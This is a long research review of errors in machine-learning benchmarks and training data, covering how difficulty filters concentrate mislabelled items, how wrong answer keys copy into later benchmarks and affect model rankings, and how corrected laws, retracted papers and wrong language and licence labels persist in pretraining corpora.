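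Some labels come from a rule. In VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, the official answer to each question is the most common of ten people's answers. For 19% of a sample of 50,000 questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. That figure measures disagreement, and some of those answers may be correct. ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, gets its labels from the way the photographs were taken, so a label can be true even when nobody could recognise the object from the picture.

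Models can also cause label errors. A model generated the pictures in ImageNet-D, and each picture's label is the category the model was asked to draw, so the label is wrong if the model draws something else. In ReaL, models only suggested labels, but raters could not accept the right category if no model had proposed it.

### How difficulty filters collect errors

When models approach full marks on a benchmark, builders often make a harder one by keeping only the items that models fail. This also keeps mislabelled items, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

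Suppose 300 of the 10,000 items in a collection (3%) have wrong labels. A benchmark builder removes every item where a model's answer matches the label, which leaves 270 (90%) of the wrongly labelled items. The share of errors in the new benchmark then depends on how many of the 9,700 correctly labelled items the model gets wrong.

| Correctly labelled items that the model fails | Items kept | Wrong labels among them | Share wrong |
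|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,120 | 270 | 5% |
| 20% | 2,210 | 270 | 12% |
| 10% | 1,240 | 270 | 22% |
| 5% | 755 | 270 | 36% |
| 1% | 367 | 270 | 74% |

No one has added an error at any point. The better the model, the fewer sound items remain to dilute the bad ones. Guo writes the relationship as

θ = π*c* ÷ *f*

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the items kept, π is their share in the original collection, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive, and *f* is the share of all items that survive. In the last row, π is 0.03, *c* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.0367, which gives 0.74.

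To measure the effect, Guo ran public image classifiers on ImageNet's validation set. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, is marked wrong on about a quarter of the images. By ReImageNet's standard, 28% of those images have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. All 66 classifiers in the main group are marked wrong on the same 1,892 images. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those have a wrong label. By ReaL's standard, the share is 69%. Each time the number of images failed by every classifier halved, the share with a wrong label rose by a factor of about 1.4.

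Only 11% of those 1,833 images showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier could identify, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark wants. Another 26% had correct labels but showed several objects.

With θ at 61%, π at 11.1% and *f* at 3.8%, the formula gives a *c* of about 21%, so the filter removed nearly four-fifths of the wrongly labelled images because at least one classifier had given each of them the same wrong label as ImageNet. The error rate still rose because the filter kept only about 1.6% of correctly labelled images. A wrongly labelled image was therefore about 12.5 times as likely to be kept as a correctly labelled one. At that ratio, the filter would raise a 3% error rate to 28%.

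Filtering can produce a set with a high share of wrong labels even when the original collection has few. In CIFAR-10, another image set, only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the most common human answer. But some classifiers make so few mistakes on it that the strictest filters kept between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabelled.

Guo's tests on ImageNet use filters like those of published benchmarks, but the builders of those benchmarks may also have removed bad items by hand. ImageNet-Hard kept images for which a model called CLIP failed to give the labelled answer in any of 324 enlarged crops. Its builders discarded 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the benchmark's images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, none of the accepted answers matches an object that ReImageNet's annotators found.

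ImageNet-A, which kept photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers had failed to classify correctly, had a much lower error rate. A single human annotator could decide on 140 of 200 sampled images and judged 10% of the labels wrong, with a margin of 5% to 16%, which is no worse than ImageNet itself. After the filtering, the builders had asked people to pick out clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many of the errors. When Guo imitated the filter on ImageNet without that step, 24% of the remaining labels were wrong, up from 6.5% before filtering.

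Correcting the labels in ImageNet-Hard changes the scores less than the error rate suggests. If the correct categories are added to the accepted answers, the best model's score on the ImageNet half rises from 62.5% to 70.5%, but answers that match the wrong labels still count as correct. If only the correct categories are accepted, the score on images that contain at least one ImageNet category rises from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gains points for correct answers that had been marked wrong, but loses points for wrong answers that had matched the wrong labels. Models in the top ten moved by two places at most.

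Benchmark builders can avoid most of this by checking the labels of the items that remain after filtering. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified and kept the 444 for which both rounds of relabelling found only the object in the original label. This left less than a tenth of the images, but they were still difficult. A separate group of 36 models scored 44% on them, compared with 22% on the full selection.

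Guo's measurements cover images, and the share of errors will differ for text and code. The SWE-bench Verified audit is still consistent with Guo's results, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed and found most of them flawed. Humanity's Last Exam also kept questions that models had failed, which could explain part of its high error rate. Working out how much would require the error rate among the questions it rejected.

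### Why there is no overall error rate

| Benchmark | Rate | What it counts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 42% of 350 problems | Problems corrected or removed | Models, then people |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 29% | Answers contradicted by research papers | A model, with experts checking a sample |
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% of 138 tasks that a model often failed | Flawed tests or descriptions | Software engineers |
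| ImageNet | 11.1% of labels | Named object not in the picture | Human annotators |
| MMLU | 6.49% of questions | Any error in the question, options or key | Human reviewers |
| Omni-MATH | 5.6% of 4,428 problems | Problems that can't be graded against one exact answer | One mathematician |
| 15 Arabic sets | 5.3% of items | Items removed | Three models in agreement |

Averaging these rates would not give a meaningful figure. For example, the average of FrontierMath's 42% and Omni-MATH's 5.6% is 24%, but this gives FrontierMath's 350 problems the same weight as Omni-MATH's 4,428. Pooling the problems gives 394 out of 4,778, or 8%, which mostly reflects Omni-MATH. Both figures also mix corrected problems with questions that had lost their diagrams.

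The share of items that models flag is not an error rate either. To convert it, one needs the models' precision (the share of their flags that are right) and their recall (the share of errors that they flag):

error rate = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

Guo measured the precision and recall of two models that judged ImageNet labels. The models agreed that 7.5% of 292 random images were mislabelled. Correcting that figure for their precision (0.68) and recall (0.47) gives 10.9%, close to the 11.0% that people found. But the same models caught only 7% of the wrong labels that the human annotator found in ImageNet-A, so a correction worked out on one collection can fail on another. The 5.3% in the Arabic audit could be above or below the true rate, depending on how well its three models judge Arabic exam questions.

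Comparing these rates with the fungal ones is even harder. Nilsson and colleagues got their 10% to 21% by looking for records that contradict one another, and the estimate covers only records that had a close match. Most of the benchmark audits checked whether each answer was right, which a proof can settle in mathematics. Without a voucher specimen, a mycologist often can't determine whether a fungal record is correctly identified. Copying also makes the fungal records less independent of one another.

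The same error rate also has different consequences in benchmarks and sequence databases. Every benchmark item normally counts equally, whereas a wrong fungal name does harm only when a search returns it. One misnamed record of a common species can mislead more people, if it tops thousands of searches, than a hundred that never match anyone's sequence.

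## How do benchmark errors pass into later benchmarks and rankings?

Benchmark builders often start from questions others have published and usually copy the answer key too, so a wrong answer can reappear in later benchmarks. Auditors have traced individual errors back to their source, but their work doesn't show what share of all benchmark errors are copies. Model rankings mostly stay the same despite such errors, though they can change if one model matches the wrong answers much more often than its rivals do.

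### Four ways to reuse a question

Suppose the answer key to the false chanterelle question wrongly gives option C, Cantharellales, instead of Boletales. A difficulty filter will probably keep the question, because strong models will answer Boletales and be marked wrong.

Another builder might rewrite the question, perhaps adding six more options to make guessing harder, but the answer key would still give Cantharellales. A translator who puts the question into Spanish has no reason to check the taxonomy, so the answer remains C.

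Some benchmarks test models that judge other models' replies. To build one, developers collect pairs of replies to existing questions and label the reply that matches the answer key as better. When the key wrongly gives Cantharellales instead of Boletales, the reply ending in Cantharellales is labelled better, and a judge that prefers the correct reply loses a point.

These are all inherited errors. The same operations can also cause transfer errors, where the original key was right but no longer fits. If a question asks which word begins with a vowel and the key is "apple", the Spanish version will have the key "manzana", which begins with a consonant. Adding options can also cause a transfer error if one of the new options is correct.

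### Finding items that strong models get "wrong"

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on copied errors. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Four, RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, test whether a model can pick the best of several replies. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions written by experts. GSM-MC and MATH-MC are multiple-choice versions of two older sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

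If a key is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones. If it is wrong, they should match it less often. Land and Bikel tested for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of each question together. Their formula for the probability that model *m* matches the key on item *i* is

*P*ᵢₘ = *c*ᵢ + (*d*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) × σ(*a*ᵢ(θₘ − *b*ᵢ))

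Here θₘ is the model's ability, scaled so that the average across models is about 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. The item's floor, *c*ᵢ, is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, which is about 0.25 for a guess among four options. Its ceiling, *d*ᵢ, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. Its difficulty, *b*ᵢ, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and *a*ᵢ sets how steep the curve is there. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

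The table shows how often models would match the answer key on an item with *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25 at different ceilings.

| Model's ability (θ) | Ceiling of 1 | Ceiling of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 26% | 25% |
| 0 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.4% |

Weak models guess in both cases, so they reveal almost nothing about the key. The strong models' answers show which curve fits.

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which the better models generally did better, which kept most suspect items from distorting the scale. With those abilities fixed, they went through 19,164 items, including those 16,300, fitted each one twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0, and calculated

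Δℓᵢ = ℓᵢ(*d*ᵢ = 0) − ℓᵢ(*d*ᵢ = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well a curve fits the answers. A positive result means that the falling curve fits better, so the key is suspect. Estimating the ceiling directly was less reliable because the fitting program sometimes settled on a poor solution. For example, it gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, while the comparison of the two forced ceilings flagged the item.

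Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had wrong labels, not counting items where more than one answer was defensible. About 81% of the 874 items with a positive score were wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the items that the method did not flag. Without the formula, counting how many of the ten most capable models disagreed with the key gave 91.5% for the top 200, so most of the signal comes from the disagreement of strong models.

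These percentages depend on the judgment of GPT-5.4, which read up to three model explanations supporting each key and up to three supporting the main alternative, then decided whether the key was right. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but leaving it out of the calculation hardly changed the order of the suspect items. Mistakes that strong models share are a more serious concern, because the method would then flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 would probably also judge it wrong.

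Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, although they assumed that all the keys were right because two experts had independently answered each question correctly. On these six, weaker models guessed, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible alternative. A high score is therefore a reason to check an item, but it doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

### Errors traced to an earlier benchmark

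Land and Bikel reviewed by hand every item outside GPQA Diamond with a score above 0.05, so the cases they traced don't depend on GPT-5.4's judgment. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the GSM8K key gives 150, as if Nancy ate one apple a day. GSM-MC has the same key, and its four options don't include 240.

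In another problem, Sasha scores 14 points in one basketball game and 4 in the next, but the answer key lists her total as 14. GSM-MC includes the correct answer, 18, as a wrong option. Its builders took the wrong options from model predictions marked incorrect, so 18 was probably included because models had solved the problem but their answer didn't match the key.

A third error arose when one benchmark adapted a problem from another. SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, includes one about a hawk that drops its prey from a height of 180 metres. SciBench correctly gives the length of the prey's curved path as 209.1 metres. In MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the problem became a question with ten options, and the answer key gave 198.7 metres. JudgeBench then took the question from MMLU-Pro and paired a reply of 198.7 with a reply of 202.7. Both are wrong, but a model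 scores the point only if it prefers the first.

Another error arose when MMLU-Pro adapted a question from MMLU, and it passed into JudgeBench. The virology question asks how viruses most commonly kill cells, and the answer marked correct is "induces apoptosis", meaning that the virus triggers the cell's self-destruction. A model wrote extra options for MMLU-Pro, including one in which the cell bursts as the virus multiplies. That answer is equally defensible, but JudgeBench penalises models for choosing it.

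An error in one RM-Bench label can carry over to as many as nine comparisons, because the benchmark includes concise, detailed and formatted versions of both the better and the worse reply. Shortening the better reply could also make it worse than the other reply. In one case, a user wanted a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The reply labelled better restates the request in one sentence and contains no code, while the reply labelled worse has a working program. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hardest chat group.

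Copied errors were much rarer in GSM-MC, where only three of 1,317 items scored above 0.05, and one of those was ambiguous rather than wrong. In JudgeBench, six of the 102 knowledge items scored above 0.05, all from MMLU-Pro. The method can miss errors, so these are not full error rates, but they suggest that some chains pass on far more errors than others.

### Reusing ImageNet's categories

Some benchmark builders copy only an earlier benchmark's list of categories and collect new pictures. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, the paper describing the ReImageNet relabelling, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) examined six such test sets derived from ImageNet. They reported that annotation errors in these sets occur at 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's rate and concluded that the sets inherit and amplify its errors.

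Their figures don't support that comparison, because the ratio between them is not a ratio of label error rates. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. For ImageNet, they counted how often that answer was wrong according to the corrected labels, which measures the models' mistakes. For the derived sets, they counted how often it differed from the existing labels, which measures the models' mistakes and the label errors together.

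Subtracting the first rate from the second is more useful, because it gives a minimum share of wrong labels in each derived set, assuming the models make shared mistakes equally often on both. Those minimums are 1.5% to 5.8% of the images, below the roughly 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet. The true rates may be higher, but there is no evidence here that the derived sets have a higher error rate than ImageNet. The pictures are also new, so the errors are not strictly inherited. If two ImageNet categories overlap, annotators can confuse them again without copying an earlier mistake.

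### When a check repeats the mistake

Benchmark builders who generate answers with a program sometimes verify them by running the program again. This catches a corrupted file but not an error in the program. Xiao and Cai (2026) found an example in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, their audit of nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules, such as tax instructions, to particular cases.

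OpenExempt, one of the nine, contains questions about how much of a bankrupt person's property is safe from creditors. A program calculates the most that each legal exemption can protect. It applies every exemption only once, even where, according to the builders' notes, a couple can claim it twice. For one car worth $8,200, it gives a maximum of $4,450, but a later program in the same benchmark protects the whole $8,200 under the same exemption. At least one of these amounts must be wrong by OpenExempt's own definitions, yet rerunning the first program reproduces all its published values exactly.

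Later tasks also include the doubtful amounts, which models receive as steps already solved. In one such task, Xiao and Cai found conflicts with the final answers in 33 of the 100 records. To measure the effect, they wrote a version with clearer assumptions about ownership and gave three models 69 cases with the published steps, corrected steps, or no steps.

| Model | Published steps | Corrected steps | No steps |
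|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 of 69 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

Every model did best without the steps that were meant to help it. The published steps mostly harmed Haiku, and correcting them did not help Gemma, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Each model answered each case only once under each condition, so differences of one or two cases are unreliable.

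A faulty program can also produce a correct final answer. In DeonticBench, another of the nine benchmarks, the taxpayer Alice should receive a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her dependent father. The reference program counts her father twice and leaves Alice out, but the total is still $4,000, so the answer passes. A developer who trained a model on that program, or used it for another family, would reuse both mistakes.

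LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, introduced an error when it reused an older set of tax questions called SARA. It kept SARA's answers but gave models only excerpts of the tax law. For at least one question, the answer is correct under the full statute, but the excerpt lacks the tax rates needed to work it out.

### Do researchers switch to corrected versions?

CoNLL-03 is a good test case because researchers have been correcting it for years. It consists of 1990s news articles in which annotators marked the names of people, places, organisations and other things. It became the standard benchmark for software that finds names in text. The usual score, F1, combines the share of the software's answers that are right with the share of the marked names it finds.

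Five teams released corrected English versions between 2019 and 2024. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) compared several of them and then produced their own, CoNLL#, which changes 457 labels in the test set. Two earlier versions, CoNLL++ and ReCoNLL, differed on 276 labels. Rueda and colleagues checked each one and agreed with CoNLL++ in 69% of cases, with ReCoNLL in 27%, and with neither in the rest.

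Some of the disagreements are about the labelling rules. Under the original guidelines, "Japan" is a location even when it means the national football team. A third version, CoNLL-CODAIT, relabelled such teams as organisations. That may be more sensible, but it changes the task as well as correcting the data. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) describes many of CoNLL-CODAIT's corrections as fundamentally incorrect.

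Rücker and Akbik (2023) built *CleanCoNLL* by rechecking CoNLL-CODAIT and correcting it further. They also imported links to Wikipedia from another dataset, whose annotators had linked one mention of "England" to the country instead of its football team. This inherited error produced a wrong label, which Rücker and Akbik found and fixed.

Their version changes 7% of the original labels. They examined 100 supposed mistakes by a strong model on the original data and found that the model had been right in 47. On the corrected data, the model had been right in only 6 of 100. The same two people corrected the labels and judged the mistakes, which may make the new version look better than it is, but probably not by enough to explain such a large difference.

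Researchers have only partly adopted corrected benchmarks. Rueda and colleagues describe CoNLL++ as the most widely adopted corrected test set, but add that the overwhelming majority of new models still train on the original data. They give no counts for either statement. Volkov and colleagues similarly report that researchers still mostly use the 2012 labels for ImageNet, despite several published corrections.

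One likely reason is that a score on a corrected test set can't be compared directly with two decades of published scores on the old one. Having five corrected versions to choose from makes comparison harder. A team could report scores on both the original and a corrected version, which takes little extra work if the model's answers can be rescored.

### How a worse model can come first

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and its answer key is wrong for 600 of them (6%). Model A answers 98% of the other 9,400 correctly and matches the wrong key on 10% of the 600. Model B answers 95% of the 9,400 correctly but matches the wrong key on 60% of the 600.

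| | Points from 9,400 sound questions | Points from 600 wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9,212 | 60 | 92.7% |
| Model B | 8,930 | 360 | 92.9% |

Model B comes first even though it knows less. In general, let *q* be the share of wrong keys, *L* the better model's lead on sound questions, and *M* the amount by which the other model matches wrong keys more often. The order reverses when

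*qM* > (1 − *q*)*L*

The next table gives the smallest difference in matching wrong keys, in percentage points, that cancels a given lead.

| Share of wrong keys | Lead of 0.5 points | Lead of 1 point | Lead of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | 99 | Impossible |
| 3% | 16 | 32 | 97 |
| 6% | 8 | 16 | 47 |
| 12% | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

When few of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, the errors threaten only the ranking of models with similar scores, but when 40% are wrong, even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes as the benchmark could determine which model ranks higher.

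Land and Bikel found a difference of 40 points, nearly as large as the 50 in the example. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, trained to score replies according to what people prefer. On the preference items flagged as mislabelled, it agreed with the label 78% of the time, while similar models averaged 38%. In a benchmark with 6% wrong keys, that difference would cancel a lead of about two and a half points.

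The model's training data may have included the benchmark labels, or the developers may have tuned the model too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the developers had not released the training data.

### What happened to the order in real audits

Correcting a benchmark's answers has usually changed scores much more than rankings. Rueda and colleagues tested three models on their corrected version of CoNLL-03. Each scored 2.3 to 2.7 points higher than on the original, and their order stayed the same. Xiao and Cai corrected 27 of the 300 answers in RuleArena Tax, which were wrong because a program had not applied an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. All three models tested scored higher and stayed in the same order, although Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 cases to four.

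Guo compared model rankings before and after correction on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, where about a third of the images had no correct label. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.93, so only about 3.5% of model pairs swapped places. FrontierMath's ranking also stayed similar after an even larger revision.

The order of the models did change in some audits. When Rücker and Akbik trained four models on each version of CoNLL-03, the best two swapped places. But they were 0.1 points apart both before and after, and scores on the original data varied by more than that between training runs, so the benchmark had never reliably ranked one above the other.

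ImageNet is a more meaningful case. EfficientNetV2 scores 87.1% on the original labels, ahead of the largest SigLIP 2 model at 86.7%. On Volkov and colleagues' new labels for the same images, SigLIP 2 leads by 89.0% to 88.2%. EfficientNetV2 learned from ImageNet's own labels, while SigLIP 2 learned mainly from pictures with captions. On single-label images where the new label contradicts the old one, SigLIP 2 was right 43% of the time and EfficientNetV2 37%, as one would expect if EfficientNetV2 had learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. But part of the change arises because the new labels also accept any of several objects in a picture.

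Faulty scoring programs can distort scores more than wrong answer keys. LegalBench's scorer for the SARA tax questions deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as about $26 million. The scores of the three models tested rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 after this and a smaller fault were corrected. GPT6 Luna fell from first place to last, but it had led by a single answer.

The margin between leading models is often smaller than the effect of plausible label errors. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) added realistic errors to the boxes that label vehicles and other objects, and one detector's score changed by more than its lead over the previous best method. This does not show that the two methods would swap places, because the same errors might have affected the other method equally.

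A published ranking therefore deserves the most suspicion when the top models have similar scores and one of them was trained on the benchmark's labels or on data from the same source.

### One-way copying

Questions are mostly copied in one direction, from an older benchmark to a newer one, whereas a copied fungal name goes back into the same database, where the next submitter can find it. JudgeBench's faulty hawk question doesn't return to SciBench, whose answer is still right, and GSM-MC adds nothing to GSM8K. Copying puts an error in more places but doesn't raise the source's error rate.

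Copied benchmark items are also easier to trace than copied species names in sequence databases. Land and Bikel could trace the hawk question back to a numbered exercise. Guo matched 5,646 ImageNet-Hard pictures to their ImageNet originals by comparing small thumbnails, even though some of the pictures had been altered. By contrast, someone who finds a wrong fungal name usually can't tell which earlier record, if any, the submitter copied it from.

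Copied benchmark items, like copied fungal records, are not independent evidence. If a model loses a point on the apple problem in both GSM8K and GSM-MC, this should not be counted as two failures. Similarly, good results on both benchmarks are weaker evidence of its ability than good results on two unrelated benchmarks.

Correcting a benchmark also does not automatically correct copies of its questions. If MMLU-Pro's maintainers fixed the hawk question, JudgeBench would still have the old label. JudgeBench's maintainers would have to remove the pair of replies, because neither gives the right distance.

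## Do corrected errors stay in pretraining text, and do models repeat them?

Official corrections often don't make it into the text used to train language models. One legal dataset still contained 95.5% of the corrected errors that a search could test for. Models also give the wrong version of many corrected passages, but nobody has shown that they learned these errors from the copies researchers have found.

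### Corrections as separate documents

A GenBank record has a field for the organism's name that its submitter can change, but pretraining text has no field for what a document claims. An error is a sentence somewhere in a document, and its correction is usually another document. The European Union, for example, corrects a published law by issuing a corrigendum, a notice that gives the replacement wording, and leaves the original publication unchanged.

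The French version of a 2002 directive on working time in road transport required employers to keep records for at least one year, which a corrigendum changed to two. A model trained on only the original text learns to predict "one". Adding the corrigendum may not help much, because it contains both the wrong and the corrected wording, and training treats the two documents as unrelated.

### EU law and internet standards

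Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched four public training datasets for material that official bodies or journals had since corrected or withdrawn. The first was EurlexResources, a collection of EU legal texts. Gracia looked for 3,847 corrections, each to a single language version (French, Italian or English) of an EU act. The dataset contained the act for 2,960 of them, and Gracia could distinguish the wrong wording from the corrected wording for 2,082. The act still had the wrong wording in 1,989 of those cases.

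The dataset's builders collected acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda among the 337,204 documents checked. The 95.5% therefore measures what the builders left out, and is weak evidence of how far errors spread.

Many of the errors were minor. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 fixed serious errors by changing the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Without the scope changes, which Gracia considers the most debatable group, 20 remain. Of the 46 errors, 21 were in acts still in force.

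Copying on the wider web was much rarer. Gracia searched FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection of web pages, for 1,764 French and Italian errors and found at least 124 (7.0%) of them. A further check lowered the count to about 116. Nearly all the confirmed pages were outside the EU's own websites. The rate was 11.0% for Italian and 2.4% for French.

For internet standards, Gracia took errors that the standards' editors had verified and searched for them in a sample of FineWeb, the English counterpart. Of 2,321 errors, 60 (2.6%) appeared in pages crawled more than a month after the error was reported. The corrected wording appeared in a later page for only two of the 60. These counts depend heavily on the date used. A stricter rule based on each correction's last update left only two errors in total.

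The web figures are minimums, since Gracia read at most five pages per legal correction and the English sample is about 1/150 of the full collection. They also can't be compared directly with the 95.5% from the legal dataset, because that search covered acts known to have contained the error, whereas on the web a passage that nobody had copied counted as a zero.

### Retracted papers in a scientific corpus

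The fourth dataset was peS2o, a collection of scientific papers in the larger pretraining corpus Dolma. Gracia matched the titles and years of 38,422 retracted papers against it and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them, or roughly one in three. In a checked sample, 79% of the papers had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the corpus.

A retracted paper's results may still be correct, for example if it was retracted for plagiarism or duplicate publication. Among the matches, the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, a paper mill or manipulated peer review for 22%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%.

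Retracted findings can also enter a corpus through other papers. Gracia found that 212 of 397 randomly sampled retracted papers (53%) had been cited at least a year after retraction. An attempt to measure how the citing papers used the retracted ones failed its quality check. None of the 24 citations that the check did confirm mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

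### How reliable are Gracia's figures?

Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, produced most of the readings and judgments, and separate sessions of the same model checked them. A law student reviewed the published legal examples and a few other items. Sessions of one model can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two lawyers.

Six quality checks failed. In the legal dataset, the first search rule passed only 24 of 30 test cases, so Gracia changed it, and the new rule passed 30 of 30 on a fresh sample. Two attempts to estimate a copying rate for FineWeb-2 also failed, so the study has only a minimum count. Gracia wrote down the plans in advance and reported both the failures and the predictions that turned out wrong.

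Gracia also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measurement instrument used in the study and has filed patent applications. The data and scripts are public, and anyone can check whether a given sentence appears in a given act, which makes the legal dataset result easier to trust than the severity ratings or the scoring of model answers.

### What models answered about corrected laws

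Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and corrected texts, and put them to five models without providing any documents. Gracia chose the models, which ranged from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 235B, because they were available locally or from a French host.

Of the 295 answers, 57 gave the wrong version, 70 gave the corrected one, 167 gave neither, and in the remaining one the model said it did not know. The wrong version made up 45% of the 127 answers that gave either version, but only 19% of all answers. Because there were few questions, the 45% could be anywhere from 31% to 60%.

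Guessing between the two versions would give about the same result. No comparison questions covered passages that had never needed correction, so these models may simply be poor at recalling EU law. All five models gave the wrong version on three questions. On one of these, about plastics that touch food, they answered that a certain test was optional, as in the original text, but the corrected text makes it mandatory. They may have learned the original, or "optional" may just be the natural guess.

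Gracia then showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which applied. They chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and naming the act made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage was dated and labelled as the original or the corrigendum, those four chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and Mistral 7B did so 65% of the time.

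The labelled test was easy because the labels nearly revealed the answer, but it suggests that a research tool could avoid many of these mistakes by supplying the correction along with the text. Gracia tested the labels only in prompts, so it is unknown whether they would also help if developers added them to training data.

### Do chat models recognise retracted papers?

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate the quality of 217 widely discussed papers, most of them retracted, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The team also asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. It agreed about two-thirds of the time, though other research may have supported some of the claims.

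Asking directly about retraction worked only slightly better. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers that had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training cut-offs. The models answered that 82% to 88% of the papers had not been retracted. They often explained that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction, so they may have been searching the prompt instead of recalling anything.

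The models had learned about some of the retractions, however. They recognised 12% to 18% of them and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of other papers as retracted. All three recognised the same 14 papers, whereas fewer than one would be expected by chance. They usually gave the wrong reason for a retraction.

A model with web access can look up the retraction notice, but many tools failed to do so in 2025. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for researchers did not answer all five correctly for any paper. Newer versions may do better.

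### Language labels

Pretraining text doesn't record whether a document is true, but many corpora label each document with its language. Software assigns the label by comparing the text with samples of known languages, much as a biologist identifies a fungus by its closest match. Both methods tend to fail when the candidates are closely related.

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known audit of these language labels. Volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections and found no correct sentences in 15 of them. In mC4, a large multilingual corpus, 16% of lines were in the wrong language when all languages were weighted equally, but 2.3% when they were weighted by size. Most of the text was correctly labelled, but some of the smaller languages had very little usable text.

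Newer audits have found the same imbalance. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports checks of the HPLT web corpus by its own builders. Language labels were 98% to 100% correct for German, Czech and other large languages, but only 69% correct for Asturian, a small language of northern Spain. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) examined 100 samples labelled as Lombard, a language of northern Italy, from a later version of the corpus. Only 12 were usable Lombard, and much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese.

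A correct language label doesn't guarantee useful text, either. All the Lombard samples from another corpus, CulturaX, were in the right language, but 93% were boilerplate, mostly encyclopedia stubs written by bots. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) used an AI agent to look for systematic faults in the Slovak part of FineWeb2 and had a native speaker check samples. A rule for finding Czech labelled as Slovak selected 0.12% of documents, and only about half of those checked were faulty. By contrast, a network of machine-generated pages made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words.

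### Licence labels

Dataset licences, which set the terms on which others may use the data, are useful for studying errors because people copy licence labels from one place to another. A wrong licence doesn't change what a model learns, however. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, checked the licences of 1,858 datasets used to adapt models after pretraining. About 70% had no licence recorded on the main hosting sites. Depending on the site, the recorded terms were too permissive for 16% to 29% of the datasets. Contributors had often attached the licence for a project's code to its data, which is a transfer error.

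Licence terms also disappear as people build on one another's work. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Licences with few conditions reached the end of the chain 95.1% of the time. Each type of stricter licence, such as those that ban commercial use, did so less than 7% of the time.

These chains overlap heavily because thousands of applications depend on a few popular datasets. A changed licence is not always a mistake, since the law may not require a model to keep the licence terms of its training data. But some labels were plainly wrong. For example, Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under a licence that allows almost any use.

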